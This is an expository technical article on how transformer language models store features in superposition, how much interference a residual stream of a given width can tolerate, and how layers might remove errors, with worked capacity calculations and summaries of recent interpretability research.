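# Denoising and error correction of intermediate representations in transformer networks

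## What a transformer stores, what damages it, and what counts as repair

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all large language models. It turns text into a list of vectors, revises them layer by layer, and uses the last vector to predict the next word. The vectors in between are its intermediate representations. They appear to hold many more pieces of information than they have coordinates, so the pieces overlap and interfere with one another, yet the predictions are mostly good. To explain this, researchers who study denoising and error correction ask how much information a vector of a given width can carry, and whether later layers correct the errors left by earlier ones or the network simply works despite them.

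### The residual stream

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one. It then keeps one vector per token position. Each layer changes these vectors in two steps, described in detail in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). First, attention compares the vector at the current position with those at the current and earlier positions, gives each a weight, and brings over a weighted mix of their contents. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately, multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes every resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The nonlinear function's outputs are the activations of the layer's neurons. A common textbook choice for this function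 is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged.

Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

x(l+1) = x(l) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Here x(l) is the vector that enters layer l, and the MLP reads the sum after attention has added its output. This running sum is called the residual stream, a view of the architecture that later work traces to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Components in different layers can pass information to one another only through this stream (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities.

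Because each layer adds its output to the stream, whatever an early layer writes, right or wrong, stays in the sum until a later layer writes something that cancels it. In the models that *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) examines, as in most modern ones, attention and the MLP read a rescaled copy of the stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation; a simpler variant, RMSNorm, only divides by their root mean square. Either way, the layers respond to the vector's direction and hardly at all to its length. So if later layers make the stream longer while an error keeps its size, the error becomes a smaller share of what each layer reads, even though no layer has corrected it.

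### Features, superposition and interference

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents: the text is in French, say, or the sentence mentions a dog. The notion is looser than it sounds. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three working definitions without holding firmly to any of them. The usual model treats each feature as a direction in activation space, the space of all values the vector could take. With m features, the stored vector is then

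h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its value, which is zero when the feature is absent. To read feature i, a layer can take the inner product of h with wᵢ. If all directions have length one and stand at right angles, the answer is exactly fᵢ.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. When the number of features m is larger than d, some directions must overlap, and the reading of feature i picks up interference, an extra amount fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) from every other active feature j whose direction overlaps with wᵢ. Superposition is the storage of more features than dimensions, along directions that are nearly at right angles.

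Sparsity could make this trade-off worthwhile. Only a small number k of the m features are active at once, because any one passage involves very little of what a model can represent. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a little-known researcher's name, which presumably appears less than once in a million tokens. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate the gain for two features, each either 0 or 1, that share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Applying a ReLU to h recovers f₁, and applying it to −h recovers f₂, unless both features are active and cancel. If each is active independently with probability p, they cancel with probability p², or one input in ten thousand for p = 0.01. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for a code that stores one feature perfectly and always reads the other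 as absent. The gain depends on the nonlinearity, because the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

People call such codes "dense" because each feature is spread across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features, and "sparse" because few features are active at once. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, as Shi and colleagues show with a counterexample. If a code stores two features at right angles, one per neuron, rotating it by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating back recovers everything.

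Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. Their toy network multiplies a list of m feature values by a matrix W to compress them into d numbers, then is trained to recover the list by computing ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x is the list and b is a learned offset. In one experiment, m was 20 and d was 5. When every feature was always active, the network stored only the five most important. A network without the ReLU does the same at any level of sparsity. As the features became rarer, the network with the ReLU stored more of them, at first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in other arrangements. Larger runs produced triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

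When features are rare, most nonzero inputs have only one active feature, so these inputs dominate the training error. On them, negative interference adds no error because the ReLU sets it to zero. A slightly negative offset b also removes small positive interference, though it shrinks the true signal too.

Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks, and four years later the evidence that it does is still mostly indirect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rely mainly on the success of sparse autoencoders, a tool described below. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* now reports direct evidence of interference, though in a very small model, a one-layer transformer whose 4,096 tokens all pass through a 256-dimensional stream. The strongest direct connection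 from the token "IN" promotes the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection usually has little effect because other paths through the network push the same continuation down, but whenever it changes the prediction, it makes it worse.

### Three features in two dimensions

The triangle from the toy networks consists of three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is −0.5.

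| Values stored | Readings along the three directions | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the cleanup is perfect at any strength. With two equally active features, the ReLU still sets the absent one to zero, but the two active ones come out at half strength. If one is less than half as strong as the other, the ReLU sets the weaker one to zero too.

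Only some of these losses are irreversible. Three equal features sum to the zero vector, which is also what an empty input produces, so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart. When two features are active, the stored vector still contains enough information to recover them. A decoder could find which two feature directions the vector lies between and solve two equations for the original values, but a single ReLU is too simple to do this.

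The same picture applies to errors from outside. Suppose one feature is active at strength 1 and something pushes the vector by 0.5 at right angles to that feature's direction. The readings become 1, about −0.07 and about −0.93, and the ReLU returns 1, 0, 0, the same output as without the push. If the push is along the feature's own direction instead, the output is 1.5, 0, 0, so the full error remains. Here, error correction means a step that reduces the error in stored features while keeping their values. The ReLU in the triangle does this when one feature is active, but not when two are.

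### Sources of damage

Interference is present on every input, so experimenters have no interference-free run of the network to use for comparison. Instead, they mostly add damage deliberately and compare the result with a run without the added damage.

The bluntest method is ablation, which removes a component's output, typically by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures how much worse the model performs. A small drop in performance may mean that the component was unimportant, or that later components compensated for its loss, an effect called self-repair. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) describes earlier work in which removing one layer caused other parts of the model to compensate.

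An experimenter can also inject a vector into the stream, which is called steering when the purpose is to push the model's behaviour one way. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the stream at an early layer toward a chosen direction, kept its length constant, and measured how far it had moved by the second-to-last layer. Experimenters can instead damage the text before the model reads it. Garg and Beck deleted words from prompts, replaced words with function words, shuffled letters and interleaved irrelevant sentences.

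Quantization saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. Each rounded weight adds a small error to the stream, so the damage occurs throughout the network. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across more than 800 evaluations, models usually still worked at 4 bits per weight but often failed at 2. Models can therefore absorb these errors only up to a limit. Qwen3-14B, for example, kept 98.1% of its above-chance accuracy at 4 bits but only 8.4% at 2.

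### Four meanings of "repair"

People may say that a damaged model "repaired itself" if it still performs well. This can mean that the disturbance shrank with depth, that correction favoured features, that the representation returned to an attractor, or that the model reached the correct output by another route. Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the others.

Shrinkage is the easiest to measure. An experimenter disturbs the stream at one layer and checks how far the damaged run is from the clean one at later layers. Small disturbances to real activations often have little effect downstream, and the region where this holds is called an activation plateau. The measurement doesn't require knowing which directions are features, so different processes can produce the same result.

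Cancellation and dilution can both limit the error that quantization adds. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that rounding the weights of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.43 percentage points over six benchmarks. When the same architecture had random weights, rounded just as accurately, the final error in the residual stream was 5.5 times as large. In the pretrained model, the new error from each block of layers tends to point against the error already in the stream. Chen and colleagues calculate that this opposition cancelled 63.4% of the relative error that the blocks would otherwise have added. Dilution, as the stream grew longer, removed another 18.4%. In the random network, the two effects together removed 0.09%. When the researchers removed the opposition in the middle blocks of the pretrained model, the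 relative error at the end rose by a factor of 2.94. Pretraining therefore produced something that slows the growth of errors without undoing them, but these measurements don't link that effect to features.

Feature-specific error correction is a stronger claim than shrinkage alone, since a network that shrank every disturbance equally would score well on a test of shrinkage while removing real information at the same rate as noise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim start from theoretical work on computation in superposition, in which a layer computes more nonlinear functions of features than it has neurons. Such a network has to keep removing interference while preserving the signal, so it should be less sensitive to pushes along generic directions than to pushes along feature directions. When one feature is active, the triangle shows this behavior, erasing the sideways push and passing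 on the push along the active feature.

To test for this, an experimenter needs feature directions, but nobody has a verified list of them for trained language models. One substitute is the average difference between activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Another comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. For now, each dictionary entry is only a candidate feature. The method has recovered known features almost exactly in toy data, but in language models there is no verified list to check its results against. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

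An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which nearby states return when the same map is applied repeatedly. An ordinary transformer has no single map to repeat because each layer has different weights, but a looped transformer runs the same block of layers many times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) defines a fixed point of a looped model as a state z* that the loop F leaves unchanged, F(z*) = z*, and notes that states tend to approach a fixed point over repeated passes. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a cyclic version, in which each layer in the loop settles into its own state and the residual stream goes through the same sequence of states on every pass.

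A state can stay fixed under repeated updates without recovering from a disturbance. Squaring 1 gives 1, but repeatedly squaring 0.99 brings it toward 0, so 1 is a fixed point but not an attractor. A stable state can also be the wrong one. This happens in the triangle example if we write the result of each ReLU back into the plane and read it again. Two features stored at 1 and 0.8 become 0.6 and 0.3 after one pass, then stay at 0.45 and 0 from the second pass on. The loop has converged to a clean state but lost the second feature.

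A model may produce the correct output on a damaged prompt through a different computation from the one it would have run on the clean prompt. Garg and Beck stress that matching outputs alone do not show that the original computation was preserved. Researchers can investigate further with activation patching. They run the model on the damaged input, replace the activations at chosen positions and layers with those from the clean run, and measure how much the logit of the correct answer changes. A large change means that the replaced activations still carried damage that affected the answer.

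The clearest example comes from steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports 146 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B drifted off topic, wrote a phrase such as "Wait, that's not right", and returned to the question. The final answer is sensible, but the off-topic words remain in the text, and later tokens still attend to the vectors computed from them.

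## How many features a layer can store and read back

With three features in two dimensions, every overlap is large. A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so overlaps can be tiny and partly cancel. A first estimate of whether a layer can read its features then requires only three numbers: the width d, the number of features m, and the number of features active at once, k.

### The noise on one reading

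Suppose each feature has a random direction whose d coordinates are independent draws with mean zero and variance 1/d. Each direction then has length close to one. The inner product of two such directions is a sum of d products, each with mean zero and variance 1/d², so it has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 4,096 this is 1/64, or about 0.016.

Now store k features, each at value 1, and read a feature that is absent. The reading is a sum of k overlaps with random signs. Their variances add up to k/d, so the standard deviation of the reading is

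σ = √(k/d)

A feature that is present reads about 1, plus noise of about the same size.

The formula does not contain m, because absent features add nothing to the stored vector. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove an exact version for Gaussian directions in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*. Given the stored vector, the readings of absent features are independent Gaussian draws with variance equal to the vector's squared length divided by d. That squared length is close to k if the vector holds k features at value 1 and nothing else. Any other content makes the vector longer and raises the noise on every reading. If only a quarter of the active directions are features that the layer reads, every width that Li and colleagues calculate quadruples.

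### A budget for 4,096 dimensions

With d = 4,096, m = 1,000,000 and k = 50, the noise has a standard deviation of √(50/4,096), or about 0.11. If the layer treats every reading above 0.5 as an active feature, an absent feature causes a false reading only when its noise exceeds 4.5 standard deviations. The chance of that is about 3 in a million, so the layer wrongly reads about 3 of the almost one million absent features as active.

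With k = 200, the noise doubles to 0.22, so the threshold is only about 2.3 standard deviations out. The chance of a false reading rises to 1.2%, which gives about 12,000 false readings, or sixty for every real feature.

The best threshold is above 0.5, because absent features vastly outnumber present ones and so have more chances to produce an extreme reading. Li and colleagues give a formula for the threshold that balances false positives and false negatives. The formula gives about 0.65 for k = 50 and 0.74 for k = 200.

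| Active features | Threshold | Absent features read as active | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.0002 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 12,000 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.74 | 400 | 24 |

The higher threshold almost eliminates errors at k = 50, but no threshold works at k = 200 because the readings of present and absent features overlap too much.

The width at which a good threshold appears follows from a standard fact about extremes. The largest of N independent Gaussian draws is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Write λ₁ = √(2 ln k) for the k active features and λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − k)) for the inactive ones. The highest reading of an absent feature is then about σλ₀, and the lowest reading of a present feature is about 1 − σλ₁. A threshold fits between them if σ(λ₁ + λ₀) is less than 1, that is, if

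d > k(λ₁ + λ₀)²

Li and colleagues prove that this threshold is correct in the limit of many features. It depends far more on k, the number of features active at once, than on m, the total number of features. For k = 50 and m = 1,000,000, the threshold is about 3,200 dimensions. Increasing m a thousandfold, to a billion, raises it only to about 4,300, while increasing k fourfold instead, to 200, raises it to about 14,500.

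### Nearly orthogonal directions

The common claim that d dimensions have room for exponentially many features is true of nearly orthogonal directions. One way to construct them is to set every coordinate to +1/√d or −1/√d at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, two such directions overlap by more than δ with probability at most 2exp(−dδ²/2). A set of n directions contains about n²/2 pairs, so a set with no overlap above δ exists as long as n is below exp(dδ²/4).

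In 4,096 dimensions, a tolerance of δ = 0.1 gives about 28,000 directions and δ = 0.2 gives about 6 × 10¹⁷. Shi and colleagues connect such constructions to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result that a set of points can be mapped into far fewer dimensions with almost no change in the distances between them.

The Welch bound says that the largest overlap among m unit vectors in d dimensions is at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))), which is close to 1/√d when m is much larger than d. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sets that reach this bound are the equiangular tight frames, in which every pair overlaps by the same amount and the vectors cover the space evenly. An example is the triangle of three vectors in a plane.

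Small pairwise overlaps do not guarantee that a layer can read back a sum of many features. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is about 0.12. If 50 active features all overlapped an absent feature by that much, with the same sign, the readout for the absent feature would be 6 instead of 0.

### Linear readings

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore separate two claims that people often conflate. Linear representation is the weighted-sum model used so far. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a fixed vector, called a probe, whose inner product with the representation recovers the feature's value to within an error ε. They require this for every input with at most k active features.

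Random directions meet this requirement if no overlap exceeds ε/k, because k such overlaps add up to at most ε. Setting δ = ε/k in the count above gives a width of about 4k² ln(m)/ε². For k = 50, m = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.5, that is about 550,000 dimensions, more than half the 1,000,000 needed to give each feature its own. At a width of 4,096, the same argument covers only four active features.

Garg and colleagues also prove that better directions and probes cannot reduce the required width by much. When m is large enough compared with k, any scheme needs a width of order (k²/log k) log(m/k). Their proof starts from Noga Alon's theorem that a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a large off-diagonal entry. In this case, the entries measure how strongly each probe responds to each feature. Since the theorem also applies to every large subset of the features, many pairs must interfere,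 and some probe must respond to many other features with the same sign.

Each probe has to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions, which is a weaker condition than the feature directions being nearly orthogonal to each other. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, yet two probes read both features perfectly because each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's direction. Cosine similarity between feature directions therefore doesn't by itself measure interference.

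Adding an offset and a nonlinear function to each probe barely changes this worst-case limit. The gap between 4 active features and 50 comes mostly from whether the inputs are worst-case or random. In the 4,096-dimensional example, suppose the 50 active features are those whose directions are closest to that of some absent feature. Each overlaps it by about 0.065, so the absent feature's probe returns about 3.2, roughly three times the value for an active feature. Random sets of 50 features almost never align this closely with an absent one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove results for both cases, using a ReLU readout of features that are either 0 or 1. For randomly chosen active sets, the readout can identify the active features when their number is up to order d/log m. When it has to work for every active set, their guarantee for equiangular tight frames covers only about √d active features.

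Even on random inputs, a purely linear readout ranks features well but reconstructs their values poorly. A formula from Shi and colleagues for uncorrelated features with equal variance gives the inner products in the example a total squared error of about 12,000, compared with a total squared value of 50 for the 50 active features. The best possible linear map reduces the error to 49.8, but only by shrinking nearly every output almost to zero. A threshold solves this problem because it can set a million small errors to zero while keeping the 50 large signals.

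### Nonlinear decoders

Basis pursuit, the classic method of compressed sensing, is a more powerful decoder that decodes all the features together. It finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the stored vector. With suitable directions, including random ones, it recovers every input with k active features exactly at a width of order k log(m/k), which reduces the dependence on k from nearly quadratic to linear.

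Li and colleagues cite a requirement of about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions for a typical input with nonnegative values, which is 990 in the example. A layer with 4,096 dimensions can therefore hold information that a single round of thresholds cannot extract. Basis pursuit usually takes many steps to solve an optimisation problem, whereas an MLP applies its nonlinear function once.

If the code and decoder are unrestricted, the limit depends on numerical precision. Specifying which 50 of a million features are active takes about 780 bits, which 49 numbers could hold at 16 bits each. Reading the features back would then require a decoder very different from an inner product.

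| What the decoder must do | Width for k = 50, m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| Identify the active set, with any code, at 16 bits per number | 49 |
| Recover typical inputs by basis pursuit | about 990 |
| Recover typical inputs with one threshold per feature | about 3,200 |
| Read every value to within 0.5, on every input, with random directions and linear probes | about 550,000 |

The largest of these widths is ten thousand times the smallest, so a claim about a layer's capacity means little unless it specifies the decoder and the inputs it covers.

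### Computing new features

A layer also has to compute new features from its inputs. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) study networks that compute the logical AND of many pairs of features, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. They ask how many neurons a network needs to be able to compute any ordered list of m′ such ANDs when only its weights can change.

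Their lower bound comes from a counting argument. Each list of ANDs is a different function and needs different weights, so the weights must contain enough bits to distinguish the lists. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and specifying one pair takes about 39 bits. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at 16 bits each holds 268 million bits, enough to specify at most about 7 million ANDs, whatever the activation function or wiring.

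In general, computing m′ features takes at least order m′ log m′ bits of parameters. A network with a fixed number of n-by-n weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight can therefore compute at most order n²/log n features. The bound also holds, with a more careful proof, if the network may err on a fixed fraction of the test inputs. The number of nearly orthogonal directions available for storing features grows exponentially with width, while the number of features the network can compute grows roughly with the square of the width.

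Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches the limit. It uses order √m′ · log m′ neurons in a constant number of layers, makes no errors, and can feed its output into another copy of itself. But the construction assumes very few active features. For v active features, the network's size grows by a factor of order v·2ᵛ·log m. When v is 50, 2ᵛ alone is about 10¹⁵, so the result has little bearing on a stream with that many active features. A different construction for deep networks, which alternates computation with cleanup layers, reaches only about d^1.5 features.

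The counting argument limits what one architecture can do across all possible lists, but a single function with a regular structure may need far fewer weights. Shi and colleagues point out that "compute the AND of every pair" is one such function, since the list of pairs is fixed, and published constructions compute it with widths below Adler and Shavit's bound.

### Reading every pair

Li and colleagues calculate how wide the stored vector must be for that all-pairs task. Each pair of features has its own unit, which adds the two readings and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold θ. Without noise the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so θ lies between 1 and 2. The researchers count only the width of the stored vector, not the half a trillion output units.

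At θ = 1.5, the pairs most likely to fail have one active and one inactive feature. There are 50 × 999,950 such pairs, or about 50 million. Each gives a false positive when the noise on its two readings adds up to more than 0.5.

Those 50 million pairs come from 50 active readings and about a million inactive ones. Since every active feature forms a pair with every inactive feature, the worst pair combines the largest noise from each group, λ₁ = 2.80 and λ₀ = 5.26 in units of σ, for a total of 8.05. If we plot each pair with its two noises as coordinates, the points fill a rectangle, or "box", and the threshold has to clear its corner. The box determines the width at which, with high probability, the layer makes no errors.

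The *expected* number of errors depends only on each pair's own chance of failing, so it would be the same if the 50 million pairs had independent noise. Independent points would fill a disc, the "ball", of radius √(2 ln 50,000,000), or 5.95. The ball extends farther than the box along the diagonal, reaching a point where the two noises add up to 8.42.

At that outermost point of the disc, both noises are 4.21. With only 50 active features, noise that large affects any of them in only about one input in 1,600. When it does, the feature fails with about 13 inactive partners at once. These rare bursts raise the average number of errors even though nearly all inputs are error-free, so keeping the average near zero can require a wider layer than making a typical input error-free. The capacity of associative memories depends on the error criterion in a similar way.

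The threshold θ is a second choice. There are only 1,225 pairs with both features active, so they produce less extreme noise than the 50 million mixed pairs, and a threshold of about 1.6 works better than 1.5. The two criteria and two thresholds give four formulas:

| Requirement | Threshold | Width to first order | k = 50, m = 1,000,000 | Limiting form, same k and m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors near zero | 1.5 | 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²) | 14,200 | 16k ln m = 11,100 |
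| No errors, with high probability | 1.5 | 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)² | 13,000 | 8k ln m = 5,500 |
| Expected number of errors near zero | best | 2k(√2·λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² | 9,800 | 4k ln m = 2,800 |
| No errors, with high probability | best | k(3λ₁ + λ₀)² | 9,300 | 2k ln m = 1,400 |

The constants 16, 8, 4 and 2 are badly misleading at this size because they apply only when ln k is negligible beside ln m. Here ln k is 3.9 and ln m is 13.8, and the last row's limiting form is too small by a factor of almost seven. With k = 50, m would have to exceed about 10⁸⁹ for that limiting form to come within a factor of two of the full formula.

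The full formulas are also approximate, because √(2 ln N) overestimates the extremes of small Gaussian samples. Correcting for this lowers the two "no errors" widths to about 9,300 and 6,000. The success rate rises gradually with width, and these values fall in the middle of that rise. In the limit of many features, a layer at the corrected width succeeds on only about 30% of inputs with the threshold at 1.5 and about 15% with the better threshold. For k = 64 and m = k⁴, Li and colleagues calculate that 99% success requires 2.2 times the corrected width.

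They tested the theory by simulation, with k = 1,024, m = k⁴ and a width 1.35 times the corrected value for the better threshold. That threshold gave no errors on 3,984 of 4,096 random draws, while a threshold of 1.5 gave no errors on only 2. The two criteria can give very different results. In an extreme case with m = k⁶⁴ and a threshold of 1.5, all 4,096 draws were free of errors at a width where the calculated average was 2.8 × 10¹⁹ errors per draw.

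Average accuracy is even less informative, because nearly all pairs have no active feature and are easy to get right. At the corrected width for the better threshold, again with k = 1,024 and m = k⁴, 85% of draws contained at least one error, yet the expected fraction of wrong outputs was 7 × 10⁻²².

Computing the ANDs directly from the noisy readings takes a stored vector of about 9,300 dimensions, because the noise from two readings adds up before the threshold can remove it. Cleaning up the individual features first takes only about 3,200 dimensions, and the ANDs computed from them are then exact. However, in this scheme the cleanup also takes one threshold unit for each of the million features, which is far more neurons than a layer has.

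### Trained codes compared with random ones

The directions in a trained model are not random draws. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, measured what difference this makes to linear readings. For each feature they take the probe that reads the feature itself at exactly 1 and picks up the least total squared interference from the others. That minimum is 1/ℓᵢ − 1, where

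ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ

is the feature's leverage and W is the matrix with the feature directions as its columns. Leverage is 1 if a feature has a dimension to itself, and smaller the more it shares. In the triangle each feature has leverage 2/3, which gives a total squared interference of 1/2, the same as two overlaps of −0.5.

The leverages of the m features add up to d. Since 1/ℓᵢ rises steeply as ℓᵢ becomes small, total interference is lowest when every feature has the same leverage, d/m. Borobia and colleagues divide a code's interference by this minimum. The ratio is 1 when leverage is even and grows as leverage becomes more uneven.

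Random codes scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005, so a ratio close to 1 is not evidence of learned structure. The researchers then examined 40 matrices from released models, made up of the decoders of 24 sparse autoencoders and 16 MLP output matrices. All 40 scored worse than random codes of the same shape, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018, the highest being from layer 17 of Qwen3-8B. Autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of a model scored between 1.0038 and 1.0065, below their counterparts from the trained model in all ten layers compared. This suggests that the unevenness comes mostly from what the model learned, although only one pair of models was available for the test.

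In the budget for k = 50 with a threshold of 0.5, an extra 20% of noise variance would raise the standard deviation of the noise from 0.110 to 0.121 and the number of false readings from about 3 to about 18, even if it affected all features equally. Since leverage is uneven, some features would do much worse than others.

A ratio of 1 does not guarantee a useful code either. Borobia and colleagues give the example of a code that stacks several copies of one set of orthogonal directions. Its leverage is perfectly even, but several features share each direction, and no decoder can tell them apart. Unused dictionary entries are another problem, because they change the leverage of all the other entries without affecting what the model computes.

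The researchers also trained 400 small networks and found that the training objective had a far larger effect than anything in the released dictionaries. Networks trained on squared error had ratios between 18.6 and 32.3, and in those networks at least one feature could not be read by any linear probe with a threshold once two features could be active. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error, which punishes large errors more, had ratios below 1.001. In these networks, probes could read every feature on every input with up to 4 active features at a width of 50 and up to 10 at a width of 400, compared with 3 and 8 for untrained random codes. Training therefore raised these limits by only one or two active features, and its advantage had begun to shrink at the largest width.

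### Where real models may depart from the budget

The random-walk argument assumes that the signs of the overlaps are unrelated. In real text, related features tend to be active together, and a model may give them related directions. If ten active features each have an overlap of +0.1 with an absent feature, the overlaps add up to 1 and the absent feature looks fully active. Correlation can also reduce error, since Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which correlated features help reconstruct one another. Real inputs probably lie between the random sets assumed in the 3,200-dimension estimate and the deliberately bad sets used for the worst-case bounds, but nobody has measured where.

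These calculations also treat each feature as either 0 or 1, but a real feature may be weakly active, and a value of 0.3 falls below every threshold used here. Lowering the threshold to catch it would produce far more false readings. At k = 50, a threshold of 0.25 gives about 12,000, as many as k = 200 gives at a threshold of 0.5. Some properties may not correspond to a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite evidence from language models of quantities that vary along curves and concepts that span several dimensions.

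Li and colleagues show that the leading term for the expected number of errors at θ = 1.5 is the same for many other kinds of random direction. Whether the "no errors" formulas hold for learned or correlated directions is an open question.

The inputs to the budget are also uncertain. Adler and Shavit note that researchers found about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the total was probably orders of magnitude higher. This uncertainty has little effect on the required width, which depends on the number of features, m, only through its logarithm. The width is roughly proportional to the number of active features, k, which is harder to estimate. Many sparse autoencoders fix this number before training (at 64 in the Pythia-160m dictionaries that Borobia and colleagues examined), so counting their active features mostly gives the number the designers chose.

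## Building a layer that removes interference

A layer has too few neurons to give every feature its own threshold. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) therefore designed a layer that removes interference from all its features together, with only a few neurons per dimension. They needed it in order to stack layers, because an error that is harmless after one layer can overwhelm the signal a few layers later.

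### How errors grow with depth

Even copying a single yes-or-no value from layer to layer can go wrong. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of a layer that computes ReLU(2x − 1). It maps 1 to 1 and 0 to 0, but it doubles any small error on a value near 1. An input of 0.9 becomes 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.2, then 0. With a second ReLU, the layer can instead compute

ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

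which is 0 for every x below 0.25 and 1 for every x above 0.75. Any error smaller than a quarter then disappears at the next layer.

Layers that compute with features in superposition also amplify errors, because each neuron reads many features and adds up the errors on all of them. Hänni and colleagues analyze a layer with random weights that computes logical ANDs. They write s, rather than k, for the number of active features, and their bound on the reading error grows by a factor of about √s per layer, so it grows exponentially with depth. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with d = 4,096 and s = 8, an error that starts at √(s/d), or 0.044, could reach 0.125 after one layer, 0.35 after two and 1 after three, which is enough to make an absent feature look present.

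### What counts as a clean reading

A feature is linearly separable if some direction gives a higher reading on every input that has the feature than on any input that lacks it. Hänni and colleagues use a stricter condition, which Garg and colleagues call linear accessibility. Each feature is 0 or 1, and a fixed probe must read its value to within ε on every input. Readings of present and absent features therefore differ by at least 1 − 2ε, whereas linear separability allows the difference to be arbitrarily small.

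The size of the gap between a feature's present and absent values matters when another layer has to use the feature. Suppose the activations are two numbers between −1 and 1, and each feature is present when its number is positive. Both features are linearly separable, but a feature counts as present at 0.001 and absent at −0.001. An MLP layer's output changes continuously with its input, so no MLP layer can map every positive number to a reading near 1 and every negative number to a reading near 0.

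Hänni and colleagues use this example to argue for something stronger, that no MLP layer can make the AND of the two features even linearly separable. That is a mistake. The smaller of the two numbers is positive exactly when both are, and three ReLUs can compute it:

min(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The case for the stricter condition survives, because min(x₁, x₂) can be tiny and the slightest noise can then change its sign.

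An error of 1/4 is too large for most purposes. A linear readout with no neurons can compute the AND of two features that accurately, since (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4 equals −1/4, 1/4 or 3/4 when zero, one or two of them are active. *Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, gives the example of a later layer that adds two such readings, one for features 1 and 2 and one for features 3 and 4. One AND is true when only features 1 and 2 are active, and neither is true when only features 1 and 3 are active. The sum is 1/2 in both cases, so the later layer cannot distinguish them.

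### The universal AND task

The same post introduced the all-pairs task as universal AND. In this task, one layer must make the AND of every pair of m features readable to within ε. Using one neuron per pair would take about m²/2 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues need far fewer neurons. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU, so it responds only if at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, a later layer averages the neurons whose subsets contain both. When both features are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. When only feature 1 is active, a neuron in this group responds only if its subset contains another active feature, which is rare when few features are active. For a fixed s and ε, the number of neurons grows as a power of log m if every input feature has its own coordinate, and roughly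 as √m if the inputs are themselves in superposition.

A layer with random Gaussian weights also solves the task if it is wide enough. A linear probe can therefore find a feature that the network never uses. Hänni and colleagues suggest this may be why Sam Marks could read the exclusive-or (XOR) of arbitrary pairs of features from language models.

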